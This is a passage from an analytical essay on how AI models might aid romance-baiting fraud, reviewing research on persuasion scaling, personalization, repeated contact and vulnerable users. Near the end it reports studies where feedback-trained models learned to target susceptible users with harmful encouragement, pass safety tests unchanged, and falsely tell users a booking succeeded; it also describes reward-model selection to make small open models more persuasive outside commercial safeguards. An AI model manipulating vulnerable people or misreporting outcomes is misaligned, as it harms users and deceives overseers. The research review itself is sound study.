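Records of income are not enough to tell cheaper contact from better persuasion. For each dollar a gang spends on conversations, it takes in

(*c* × *L*) / *k*

A model doubles this figure if it either doubles *c* or halves *k*. At the Associated Press's request, the analytics company TRM Labs traced cryptocurrency payments and found that scammers who bought AI-based tools had taken in tens of millions of dollars. That total could have come from many cheap conversations or from fewer, more persuasive ones, and the scammers would have taken in some of it without the tools.

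To separate these possibilities, researchers would need to know how many conversations a gang held, how many hours of work and how much paid model access each one took, what share of people paid and how much they lost. They would need these figures from before and after the gang adopted a model, preferably from several teams that adopted one at different times. If AI mainly makes contact cheaper, *k* should fall and the number of conversations should rise, while similar targets remain about as likely to pay. If AI mainly persuades better, more similar targets should pay after conversations of the same length.

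Account bans could provide a rough experiment, because a gang that OpenAI removes from ChatGPT loses its model at a known time. Messaging platforms could check whether the gang's workers then contact fewer people, and cryptocurrency records could show whether payments fall by more than the drop in contacts would predict. The companies already exchange some information. OpenAI, for example, began investigating the Poipet network after a lead from WhatsApp. But gangs can switch models quickly. Di Girolamo found that the code of one product for monitoring workers could connect to more than 20 AI models and providers, so a ban by one company might only briefly interrupt the work of gangs using that product.

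## Whether more capable models persuade more

How much a gang loses by switching models depends partly on how much models differ in persuasive skill. In 2024, the best evidence suggested that the leading models were hardly more persuasive than much smaller ones. In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) had 24 language models write 720 short messages on ten American political issues and measured how persuasive the messages were in an experiment with 25,982 people.

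A message from a model of average size moved readers by 5.8 points. Ten times as many parameters, the values a model learns in training, added about 2.9 points, whether the increase was from 1 billion to 10 billion or from 10 billion to 100 billion, so each extra point required a much larger increase than the one before. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, then leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI, were not significantly more persuasive than a 7-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen, although they were probably at least 40 times as large.

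Much of larger models' advantage in persuasion came from basic competence. Hackenburg and colleagues scored the messages on whether they were coherent, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side. Once they controlled for this score, a model's size no longer predicted how persuasive it was. The largest models already had perfect scores, so the researchers expected that making models larger still would add little to the persuasiveness of single written messages. They did not extend this forecast to conversations.

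### Size and later training

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, by an overlapping team, tested conversations between December 2024 and May 2025. In the study, 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Conversation was more persuasive than a 200-word message by 41% for GPT-4o and by 52% for the later GPT-4.5. A limit on how persuasive messages can be therefore does not apply to models in conversation.

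The researchers measured size by the computation used in a model's first stage of training, when it learns from a vast body of text. Ten times as much computation added 1.59 points on average. After this stage, companies train their models further, for instance to hold conversations and follow instructions, and each company does this differently. To isolate the effect of size, the researchers gave a set of open models identical later training, and among these the same tenfold increase added 1.83 points. Among models that companies had finished in their own ways, it added 0.32 points, with a margin of error from about −1.2 to 1.9, so size did not reliably predict persuasiveness.

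Two versions of GPT-4o show how much later training can matter. They were the same size, but the version from March 2025 was 3.50 points more persuasive than the one from August 2024. If each tenfold increase in computation adds 1.59 points, a developer would need about 160 times as much computation to get the same improvement from size alone. The March version was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok-3, even though outside estimates suggest those models took roughly 5 and 12 times as much computation to train.

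This shows only that size is a poor proxy for capability, although some people take it as evidence that capability matters little. OpenAI evidently changed something that made GPT-4o more persuasive, intentionally or not. A developer who tested the August version and assumed that an update of the same size would be about as persuasive would have missed a larger gain than the researchers expect from a hundredfold increase in computation.

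### Training a model to persuade

The same researchers also tried to make models more persuasive. They first trained open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most successful conversations from an earlier experiment. This added only 0.26 points, which could easily be chance.

Their second method, a reward model, worked better and left the persuading model itself unchanged. They trained the reward model on 56,283 conversations in which GPT-4o had tried to persuade volunteers, along with records of how far each volunteer's opinion had moved. It learned to predict from an unfinished conversation how persuasive the whole conversation would be. In a new conversation, the persuading model drafted at least 12 possible replies at every turn, and the participant saw only the one the reward model scored highest.

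Reward modelling made two of Meta's open Llama models more persuasive, by an average of 2.3 points. The smaller, 8-billion-parameter model rose from about 6 points to about 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The researchers conclude that people with few resources could build highly persuasive systems and avoid the safeguards on commercial models.

The reward model, however, was a version of GPT-4o, so a much larger model was choosing among the small model's replies. Someone working with only a laptop would need a smaller reward model, which might choose less well. But the researchers think their procedure understates what is possible, because the reward model could compare only replies that followed the same persuasion strategy.

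The method had less effect on commercial models, adding about 0.6 points on average. The researchers suggest that these models produce more consistent replies, so the reward model has less variety to choose from.

A fraud gang already has the kind of data this method requires, because it keeps its chats and knows who paid. The insiders don't describe any gang using the method, but one that did could make an open model more persuasive after the developer had tested and released it. Capability thresholds usually apply to the model as the developer built it, so they might not cover this gain. The possible gain looks limited, at least for opinions. The researchers estimate that the best combination of model, instructions, training and personal information would shift views by 15.9 points, compared with about 6 for the small Llama without special training. That difference is less than threefold,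 which fits Tappin's argument that persuasiveness varies much less than reach.

### AI against expert humans

Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 comparison of AI models with human experts gives a sense of what those points mean. In three experiments on British policy questions, volunteers had text conversations with either an AI model or a person, without being told which. The human persuaders ranged from ordinary survey workers to debating champions.

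| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 16 hours of paid research and 8 hours of coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |

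The researchers tried hard to help the humans win. They picked the tournament winners from 1,154 people over four rounds. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues. The top performers in most groups could win up to £1,000. The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. They scored 1 point higher with it, a difference that was not statistically significant. None of the 318 estimates for individual people was higher than the AI's average.

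The AI's one large advantage was speed. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI averaged 294 words and began almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to about 51 words and 92 seconds, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero.

The unrestricted AI wrote about 1,900 words per conversation, the restricted AI about 330 and the coached debaters about 290, based on a rough estimate that multiplies the length of a reply by the number of exchanges. When the AI and some of the world's best debaters wrote roughly the same amount, they were equally persuasive. Writing about six times as much gained the AI another 4 points.

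The volume of text AI can produce is usually discussed as a matter of reach, because AI can write to more people than a human can. But volume also matters within a single conversation, where its effect is measured as skill in persuasion tests. A developer could remove some of this advantage by limiting the length of replies, without making the model worse at arguing, though the model would then be less useful to people who want a detailed answer.

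### Factual claims and accuracy

The leading explanation for why volume helps is that it leaves room for more facts. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, models told to supply facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Other strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values, did worse. Each additional factual claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between experimental conditions.

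The experiments comparing AI with human experts support the same conclusion. Restricting the AI cut its factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Volunteers' ratings of the AI then fell most for the strength of its arguments and how much they had learned, and less for how enjoyable or understanding it was. When Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for the number of claims, the remaining difference between AI and human persuaders was too small to distinguish from zero.

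But the number of claims can't be the whole explanation. Coaching led the debaters to make about 1.6 more claims per conversation, an increase of 54%, which implies a total of about 4.6. The restricted AI made more than twice as many claims but was no more persuasive. Perhaps the debaters chose better facts or made better use of the rest of their words.

A larger difficulty comes from *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), which tested seven models on 19,145 Americans. It compared a plain request to persuade with an instruction, taken from the earlier research, to supply facts. In the second experiment, in November 2025, the effect of that instruction depended on the model. The figures below show how many percentage points each model added to the share of people who took its side.

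| Model | Plain request | Instruction to supply facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

GPT-5 fell from first place to last after one change of instruction. The margins of error are wide, but GPT-4.1 had also become less persuasive with the same instruction in an experiment three months earlier. Chen and colleagues then had a language model rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasive strategies. Heavy use of sources and numbers was almost unrelated to how much people's views shifted. Suggesting a concrete action, such as calling a state representative, was associated with larger shifts, and GPT-5 did this unusually often when given only the plain request. These are correlations, and a model may be more likely to suggest action to someone who already seems persuaded.

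A capability test that uses one set of instructions could therefore rank models in the wrong order. Hackenburg and colleagues instructed every model in their three opinion experiments to supply facts, so they may have underestimated OpenAI's models in particular.

The most persuasive models also tended to be less accurate. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* used a language model with web search to check 466,769 claims, after comparing a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate overall. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to supply facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The update that made GPT-4o more persuasive also reduced its accuracy.

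The false claims do not seem to be what persuaded people, since conversations with more of them were no more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. The UK AI Security Institute suggests that as a model keeps adding facts, it may run out of reliable ones and start using weaker material.

The researchers also told one Llama model to make information up, and it became no more persuasive. But the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so this is weaker evidence about the effect of lying than it seems. The lies in romance-baiting are also very different, because they concern who is writing and whether an investment exists. Nobody would hand over their savings to a trading platform they knew was fake, so the scam depends mainly on the false claim.

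### Whether newer models persuade better

Hackenburg and colleagues describe Claude Opus 4.6, released in 2026, as consistently the most persuasive model they tested. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 462* that Opus 4.6 and the older Claude Opus 4.1 were more persuasive than a group of models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. (Clark co-founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.) The ranking reflects the developer more than the release date, since the older Claude model beat GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, which were released months after it.

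The averages did not rise over time either. Judging by the dates, the first two experiments must have used Claude Opus 4.1, ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, because the other three models did not yet exist. The experiment with canvassers in spring 2026 used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20. The older group moved opinions by 13.9 points and the newer group by about 12.8. The comparison is fairly well controlled, since the issues and the persuasion strategy were the same. But the newer group included an xAI model instead of a Google one, and xAI's models have done poorly in other tests, so the average could hide an improvement in the Claude and GPT models.

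Chen and colleagues' benchmark offers some evidence in the other direction. Grok 4 was in both of their experiments, so it provides a baseline for comparing the other companies' models, which changed. On the minimum wage, Anthropic's lead over Grok 4 grew from 3.2 points in August 2025 to 6.0 in November. Google's grew from 1.4 to 2.9, and OpenAI's model went from 1.0 behind to 3.8 ahead. All three gained on Grok 4, but each change is small enough to be due to chance. The second experiment, unlike the first, also included only people who disagreed with the model, and it had the models argue both for and against a higher minimum wage.

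All four models in the August experiment were more persuasive than a campaign video about immigration. They raised the share of people in favour by 20.3 points on average, compared with 13.5 for the video. An earlier experiment by a team that included the same three researchers had found no significant difference between Claude 3.5 and human-made videos. The three researchers conclude that recent gains in general ability have made models substantially more persuasive. That may be right, but it relies on comparing different experiments, and neither of their own experiments tested an older model alongside its successor.

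Google DeepMind's tests for its manipulation threshold are closer to a direct comparison, and found no significant improvement from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro. Together, the results suggest that models became better persuaders between 2024 and 2025, but they do not establish a steady rise since then. Progress seems slower and less regular in persuasion than in mathematics or programming, where scores have risen quickly. None of these experiments included a model released after spring 2026, so they could have missed a recent jump.

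Slow progress would support both sides of the dispute a little. If the best models are all about equally persuasive, differences in harm between the operations that use them must come mostly from something else, as the critics say. Slow progress would also make a threshold set well above today's scores unlikely to be crossed by surprise, which is what a developer would want from an early warning.

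### Petitions, donations and purchases

Fraudsters need people to act, so experiments on actions are more relevant to fraud than experiments on opinions. Hackenburg and colleagues compared how well Claude Opus 4.6 and human canvassers persuaded people to donate to Save the Children. They chose a charity that favoured the canvassers, whose firm had raised more than £800,000 for it between 2016 and 2023. Claude still increased giving by about three times as much as the canvassers did, relative to a chat about an unrelated topic. More people donated after talking to Claude, and those who donated gave more.

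The petition experiments covered more kinds of action. In the first, in September 2025, a conversation with AI made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign. The researchers counted a signature only if the person went to a separate page and entered their name and email address. The conversation also raised the average donation to the group behind the petition by 8 pence. In a more tedious task, people could raise money by clicking up to 100 times. The conversation added only 2.3 clicks on average, and that effect was no longer significant without one petition on child poverty.

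The effect on signatures rose to 19.7 points in the second experiment, in March 2026. That experiment used newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but Hackenburg and colleagues had also replaced some of the petitions and written new instructions aimed at getting people to act. Both experiments included an instruction to supply facts about the issue, and with that instruction the effect rose from about 12 points to about 16. Better models, different petitions or both could explain that increase.

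In both experiments, conditions where people said they had learned more changed their views more but did not make them more likely to sign. The eight strategies in the second experiment raised signing by between 16.2 and 23.7 points, and the most effective let the model choose among the others. AI changed opinions mostly among people who did not yet support the cause, while most of the signatures it produced came from existing supporters. Because the choice of strategy mattered so little, Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the main obstacle to influencing behaviour may be getting people to engage at all. This fits the argument that harm depends more on exposure than on capability, although the experiments did not vary exposure.

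Instructions made a large difference in a shopping experiment. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a large catalogue. The researchers secretly picked a fifth of the books at random as "sponsored". When an ordinary search page placed these books near the top, 22.4% of people chose one. A chatbot that listed them first but described every book neutrally had a similar result, 26.8%. When the researchers told the chatbot to promote the sponsored books, the share rose to 61.2%.

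Labelling the books as sponsored and warning people in advance reduced this to 55.5%, a drop that could be due to chance. Telling the chatbot to hide what it was doing reduced it to 40.7%, but then fewer than one in ten people could identify the promoted books. The chatbot persuaded people partly by giving the other books less attention. It wrote an average of 67 more words about a sponsored book than about the others, and it often attached warnings to the alternatives. People were more likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations where it did more of this.

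Salvi and colleagues found no significant differences between the five models they used, which included DeepSeek v3.2 and Qwen3 alongside models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They conclude that this kind of persuasion is a general property of current leading models. However, with only about 80 people per model in each condition, they could easily have missed a gap of 10 points. The experiment does show that the same models, in the same interface, had a much larger effect when given a commercial goal. Although a developer can measure a model's persuasive ability in advance, the company that deploys the model decides whether to use that ability.

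The choice also mattered little to most participants. When the researchers offered them $1 instead of the book, about two-thirds took the dollar, whichever version of the shop they had used. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbot had created real conviction, since people kept a promoted book as often as one they had found themselves. The similar rates could equally mean that many people were happy with any of several books. Steering someone between similar books is much easier than getting them to send money they had not intended to spend.

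### From volunteers to fraud targets

These experiments differ greatly from fraud. Participants were paid to take part, had little to lose and usually talked for less than 15 minutes. Most discussed public policy, on which many people have no firm view, whereas a fraud target is deciding what to do with their own savings.

The advantage of volume would also shrink in romance-baiting. The fraudster pretends to be a person, and a new acquaintance who replied within a second with 300 words of facts would soon seem odd, so a model would have to write at roughly human length and speed. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI down and shortened its replies, volunteers rated it as more human, but it lost its lead over the coached debaters.

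The restricted AI would still be very effective at fraud. It moved opinions by about 9.7 points, twice as much as ordinary survey workers did, and scam compounds mostly employ ordinary people. The comparison somewhat overstates AI's advantage, because the researchers prevented human persuaders from copying and pasting, or from typing while they waited for a reply. A scam worker can do both, and has a playbook and often ChatGPT.

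Hackenburg and colleagues also warn that AI's persuasive advantage over human strangers may not extend to people the listener already knows and trusts. A successful romance fraudster becomes someone the victim knows and trusts before asking for money. From then on, a more persuasive model may be of little help to the fraudster or to a bank whose chatbot is trying to talk the victim out of paying.

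## How length of contact, personal detail and vulnerability change the effect

Trust of that kind takes weeks to build, but most persuasion experiments last less than half an hour. To study longer-term effects, some researchers contact volunteers again months after a single conversation to see how much of the effect is left. Others have the same people talk to a chatbot every day or every week.

### How long the effect of one conversation lasts

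*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports that 36% to 42% of the shift in British volunteers' opinions remained a month after they had discussed a political issue with GPT-4o. In Chen and colleagues' immigration experiment, about 58% of the effect remained after five weeks.

Hackenburg and colleagues waited much longer to follow up in their comparison of AI with human experts. In September 2026, 2,782 of the 4,055 people from their three opinion experiments rated the same policies again, a median of ten months after the conversation. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a margin of error from 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. AI's lead had therefore shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5.

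Judging by these figures, the fading seems to slow down. If 40% of an effect survived each month, only about 0.01% would remain after ten months, but Hackenburg and colleagues found that about 14% did. Perhaps most people drift back to their old view within weeks and a few change their minds for good. The studies used different models and issues, however, so we can't draw an exact curve from them.

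About four and a half months after the fundraising experiment, the researchers could no longer detect AI's effect on donations. They gave participants another £1 and asked how much of it they wanted to donate. People who had talked with AI gave 1.4 pence more than people who had talked with canvassers, compared with 14.7 pence more in the original experiment. The 1.4 pence gap could easily be due to chance.

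But Save the Children still had the money from the first round. Fraud is similar, because the victim's belief only has to last until the payment goes through. Durability matters more when harm depends on a later decision, such as a vote, or on something a person keeps doing, such as avoiding a doctor.

### Why fading could make repeated contact matter more

If one conversation changed someone's mind permanently, an operation would gain little by talking to that person again and could put all its effort into reaching new people. Fading gives it a reason to come back. Suppose that each conversation adds *a* points, and that a share *r* of the accumulated shift is left when the next conversation begins. Just after the *n*th conversation, the total shift is

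*a* × (1 + *r* + *r*² + … + *r*^(*n* − 1)) = *a* × (1 − *r*^*n*) / (1 − *r*)

As *n* grows, this approaches *a* / (1 − *r*). If each conversation adds 10 points and 40% of the shift remains after a month, someone who talks to the model every month is eventually shifted by 6.7 points just before each conversation and 16.7 points just after. At the rate Hackenburg and colleagues observed, someone who had a single conversation ten months ago would have kept only about 1.4 points.

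The same calculation shows why it is doubtful that the effect compounds. With weekly conversations, about 80% of the shift might survive from one to the next, so the total shift would approach 50 points, an enormous change in anyone's politics. People who have already heard the best arguments will probably move less each time. If each conversation only restored the original 10 points, the shift in someone who had monthly conversations would vary between 4 and 10 points, and persistence would maintain the effect without increasing it.

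Hackenburg and colleagues say the consequences of AI's advantage may depend on how often people talk with it, but they leave to future research whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect. Kalla's eight-week experiment is a reason for caution, because quiet persuasion barely moved anyone in it.

### What happens over weeks of conversation

In *Talk2AI*, Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues (2026) had 770 Italian adults talk with the same model about the same topic once a week for four weeks, in sessions of ten turns. The topics were climate change, anxiety about mathematics, and health misinformation. After every session, participants said how far the conversation had changed their opinion and how strongly they still held their original arguments. They also divided an imaginary €100 between themselves and a charity.

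The resulting public set of 3,080 conversations lets researchers follow individuals over time. It is less useful for measuring the effect of persistence, because there was no comparison group without AI and everyone in the final data had all four sessions. Only 770 of the 2,644 people who registered are in that data, and those who found the conversations tiresome were probably more likely to leave. The experimenters also told the models to point out fallacies and never to let the user change the subject, which people can do whenever they like outside an experiment.

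Other trials have measured how people come to feel about a chatbot instead of whether it changes their opinions. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text or to one of two voice modes, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended topics.

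Participants who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier at the end, saw other people less and depended on the chatbot more, even after the researchers adjusted for each person's starting levels. But Fang and colleagues did not assign the amount of use at random, and someone who has a bad month may both feel lonelier and chat for longer. On average, loneliness and time with other people both fell slightly over the four weeks. Every participant used a chatbot, so the season or a holiday could explain both changes.

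Use also varied widely. The average was 5.3 minutes a day, just above the required minimum, but the heaviest user averaged almost 28. When people choose how long they talk, the heaviest users may also be the people the chatbot affects most, which makes it hard to separate the effect of persistence from that of vulnerability.

The strongest evidence on repeated contact comes from two UK trials with 3,534 people in total, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). In one trial, people talked with a model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks, while in the other they talked with it once and answered questions a month later. The researchers adjusted the model's internal calculations to vary how strongly it encouraged a relationship with the user, for example by showing emotion or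 claiming to have had experiences of its own.

At first, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Over the same month, people became more upset about conversations ending, and their distress rose faster with the relationship-seeking versions. About 23% of participants wanted the AI more while liking it less. In a 2025 talk, *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, Gausen compared this pattern to addiction. Four weeks of relationship-seeking AI did not measurably improve people's emotional or social health.

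Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people who talk with a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more person will show this pattern. If the conversations are also about emotional rather than political topics, the estimate is one more person for every 11. For a service with a million users, that means about 43,000 more people in the first case and 91,000 in the second. The pattern is not a medical diagnosis, and most of these people may come to no harm, but even a modest risk can affect many people when a service has wide reach.

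A single conversation had much less effect. After a month of daily conversations, people who had talked with relationship-seeking versions were 5.8 points more interested in future AI companionship. Among people who had only one conversation, the difference a month later was 1.3 points, which was not significant. A developer who tested the model only in single sessions would have missed most of this effect. However, the length of contact was the same for all versions in the four-week trial, so the differences between them came from the model's behaviour. The effect depended on both persistence and design, so it is difficult to say that either mattered more.

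Not every companion has such effects. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to three weeks of either chatting with Replika, a companion app, or playing word games. According to a summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the trial had 183 participants and Replika had no overall effect on their loneliness or relationships. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot.

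A fraudster would also benefit if people followed advice more readily as they got to know an AI. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this over five short conversations about questions in physics, logic and probability. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, a consistently helpful AI persuaded them 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21%. When they didn't see the answers, the consistently wrong AI persuaded them 48% of the time and the helpful one 38%.

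In these experiments, trust was high from the start and fell only when people saw evidence that the AI was wrong, rather than growing steadily with contact. In romance-baiting, the gang uses its fake investment platform to control what evidence the victim sees. Weeks of contact may therefore help a fraudster mainly by giving them time to stage that evidence.

None of the companion trials asked users for anything of value, so they don't show whether attachment makes people more likely to agree to a later request. Gressel and colleagues ended their week-long experiment by asking participants to install an app, but they didn't ask a comparison group on the first day. The exposure view is right that single sessions miss changes in attachment and dependence, but it still lacks an experiment showing that more people act after a month of contact than after an hour.

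### What a personal profile adds

The evidence on personal detail gives less support to the fear that AI will find the perfect argument for each listener. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* tested three ways of personalizing a conversation. The first gave the model the participant's initial rating of the issue and their written reasons for it. The second trained models on earlier conversations together with nine facts about each person, such as age, gender and party. The third trained a reward model to use all this information when choosing between possible replies.

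Together, these methods added 0.43 percentage points (margin of error 0.22 to 0.64), and none added more than 1 point in any experiment. Models in the same research moved opinions by 8 to 11 points, so these methods increased the effect by about 4 to 5%. If a campaign had to give up more than about a twentieth of its audience to obtain profiles, it would do better to send everyone the same arguments. This supports the critics' emphasis on reach.

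Earlier studies had found larger effects. Matz and colleagues (2024) ran four experiments with 1,788 people, in which ChatGPT wrote messages on subjects such as exercise and charity to suit each reader's psychological profile. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) reports that these messages were significantly more influential than non-personalized ones. The outcomes included how persuasive people found a message and how much they were willing to pay or donate.

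The same paper describes a 2025 study by Salvi, Horta Ribeiro, Gallotti and West as confirming the power of personalization. GPT-4 with personal information about its listener had 81.2% higher odds of persuading them than a human without that information. If the human succeeded half the time, GPT-4 would succeed about 64% of the time. But the comparison changes both the persuader and the information, so it can't show how much of the difference is due to personalization.

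*Sensed but Not Told* (2026) highlights what researchers compare tailored messages with. Messages that fit the reader's personality or values can persuade people better than ordinary generic ones, but large studies have found that they have little advantage over messages written with a strong generic prompt. An argument full of relevant facts may already convince most people, leaving less for personalization to improve. A chatbot without a profile also learns about people as they talk. If someone objects that a policy is too expensive, any competent model will reply about cost. The "non-personalized" group in a conversation experiment therefore receives some personalization too.

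The same paper measures perceived persuasiveness separately from changes in attitude. It does so because, in earlier experiments on charitable giving, varying a chatbot's emotional language and personality changed people's trust and empathy but did not consistently change their donations.

### Whether a profile can replace weeks of disclosure

Romance-baiting gangs spend weeks learning about a target, and a criminal who bought the same information might hope to skip that stage. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test of this, a five-day trial at Google DeepMind in which 992 people asked a chatbot for advice about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day. One version of the chatbot had a summary of a long questionnaire the person had filled in beforehand, another had summaries of their previous conversations, and a third had no personal information.

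Participants felt almost equally close to all three versions of the chatbot, with average ratings of 4.22 with the questionnaire, 4.18 with memory and 4.16 with neither. Closeness grew by about 0.15 points per session in all three groups, or 0.6 points from the first day to the fifth, which is ten times the largest difference between the groups. Participants also found the chatbot more useful and competent over time. This is good evidence that time mattered more than personal detail, but everyone had five sessions, so some of the rise could come from people getting used to the study and its questions.

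After the first session, people with either personalized version were less willing to follow the advice than people with the ordinary one. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that it may feel intrusive when a new acquaintance seems to know too much. But the version with memory had nothing to remember on the first day, so its instructions to personalize must have caused its share of the reluctance. The gap narrowed over the week, and the people whose chatbot had the questionnaire caught up fastest.

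Memory had some advantages over the questionnaire. People revealed personal information at an increasing rate in every group, but the rate rose faster with the chatbot that remembered previous conversations. Those participants also accepted more of its plausible suggestions in a test at the end of the week. Both results are tentative and need further research, because they come from exploratory analyses that did not correct for the number of comparisons.

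In Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial, giving the model access to earlier conversations had little effect on attachment, though people clearly noticed it. Relationship-seeking versions seemed more personalized to people even when the models had no memory. A warm manner can apparently make someone feel known even when the model has little information about them.

A short profile may therefore be enough to choose arguments, though choosing them this way brings little benefit. It is a much poorer substitute for the rest of what happens during weeks of disclosure, when the fraudster learns how much money the target has and who might warn them, and the target gets used to confiding in the fraudster. In the Google DeepMind trial, people who used either the memory version or the ordinary version became less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. If the same happened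 in a fraud, the victim would be less likely to hear from someone who recognised the scam.

None of these trials separated the effect of knowing about a person from the effect of being familiar to them. A trial could do this by letting people talk with a chatbot for several weeks. Then either the same chatbot without its memory or an unfamiliar one with a full summary of the conversations would make the request. If the unfamiliar chatbot did just as well, a stolen profile could replace much of the gang's work.

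### How an average can hide severe harm

All the results so far are averages, which are a poor guide to harm when a few people are much more vulnerable than the rest. For example, a shopping assistant might make every user 1 percentage point more likely to waste $100. A companion chatbot might have no effect on 98% of its users but make the other 2% more likely, by 50 percentage points, to give away savings of $50,000. In a persuasion test, both would have an average effect of 1 point.

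With a million users each, each product causes 10,000 harmful payments. The shopping assistant's users lose $1 million in total, and the companion's users lose $500 million.

The formula *H* = *N* × *p* × *L* still gives the right answer, but only if *L* is the average loss among people who act on the influence. A researcher who used the amount that a typical user could lose would go badly wrong. If the other 98% of the companion's users could lose $100 each, the average over all users would be $1,098. Multiplying that by 1% gives an expected loss of about $11 per user, when the true figure is $500. The general rule is

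average of (*p* × *L*) = average *p* × average *L* + Cov(*p*, *L*)

The covariance is positive when the people who are easiest to influence also have the most to lose. In the example it accounts for $489 of the $500.

Ordinary tests are also too small to detect such a group. In Google DeepMind's test of Gemini 3 Pro, 421 people talked with the model. If 2% of them, about eight people, were as vulnerable as the companion's victims, the model would push about four of them into acting, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

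Breaking the results down by age or politics would probably not help much in finding vulnerable people. Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with human persuaders in 49 subgroups and found that AI's lead ranged from 3.3 to 9.0 points. This is reassuring about large groups, but a vulnerable 2% of people could be spread across all of them.

### Models that single out susceptible users

A model can also learn to treat vulnerable people differently. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using simulated users and a small Llama model that had already received safety training. Over several rounds, the simulated users rated the model's replies and the researchers trained it to produce more replies like the highly rated ones.

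In one scenario, users told a therapy chatbot about problems such as a temptation to take drugs. Most gave good ratings to sound advice, but some rewarded replies that encouraged the harmful behaviour. Even when only 2% of users did this, the model learned to recognise them from their background and encourage them, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. It could do this even when the descriptions of those users did not mention gullibility.

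Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this model and the original. Williams and colleagues then mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total. That did little to stop the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on the safety tests, so a developer could have concluded that the problem was solved.

They also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data, with mixed results. In a different scenario, a booking assistant had learned to tell users that a booking had succeeded when it had failed. With this filtering, it stopped lying but learned to talk users out of booking.

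Language models played all the users, so the study shows what this kind of training can produce, but not how often it happens to real people. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) later reproduced the main result, obtaining similar targeting in a separate training set-up, and contrasts it with training that hides the type of user from the model. In theory, a model trained without that information learns to please the average user because it cannot identify whom to target. Its advice might then be slightly worse for everyone instead of terrible for a few.

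Newer commercial models differ greatly in how they treat vulnerable customers. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) tested 15 models for manipulation that targets vulnerabilities such as distress or lack of knowledge, and measured how often each model pushed the customer under five conditions. The table gives the lowest and highest rates for four of these conditions.

| Model | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
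|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 2.0% | 41.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 12.2% | 80.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 16.1% | 95.3% |

The newest OpenAI model in the test hardly pushed anyone, which suggests that developers can prevent this behaviour without making a model less capable. The figures measure how likely the models were to push people, not how effective the pushing was.

The critics are right that an average persuasion score reveals little about such cases. If 2% of a product's 100 million users are vulnerable, that is 2 million people, and a model that targets them can do great harm without being especially good at persuading anyone else. But the behaviour came from training, so the exposure view only partly explains the cause. Williams and colleagues suggest looking for the behaviour in conversations like those used in training, which probably only the developer has.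 This supports better testing before release as well as monitoring afterwards.

### Who is easier to influence

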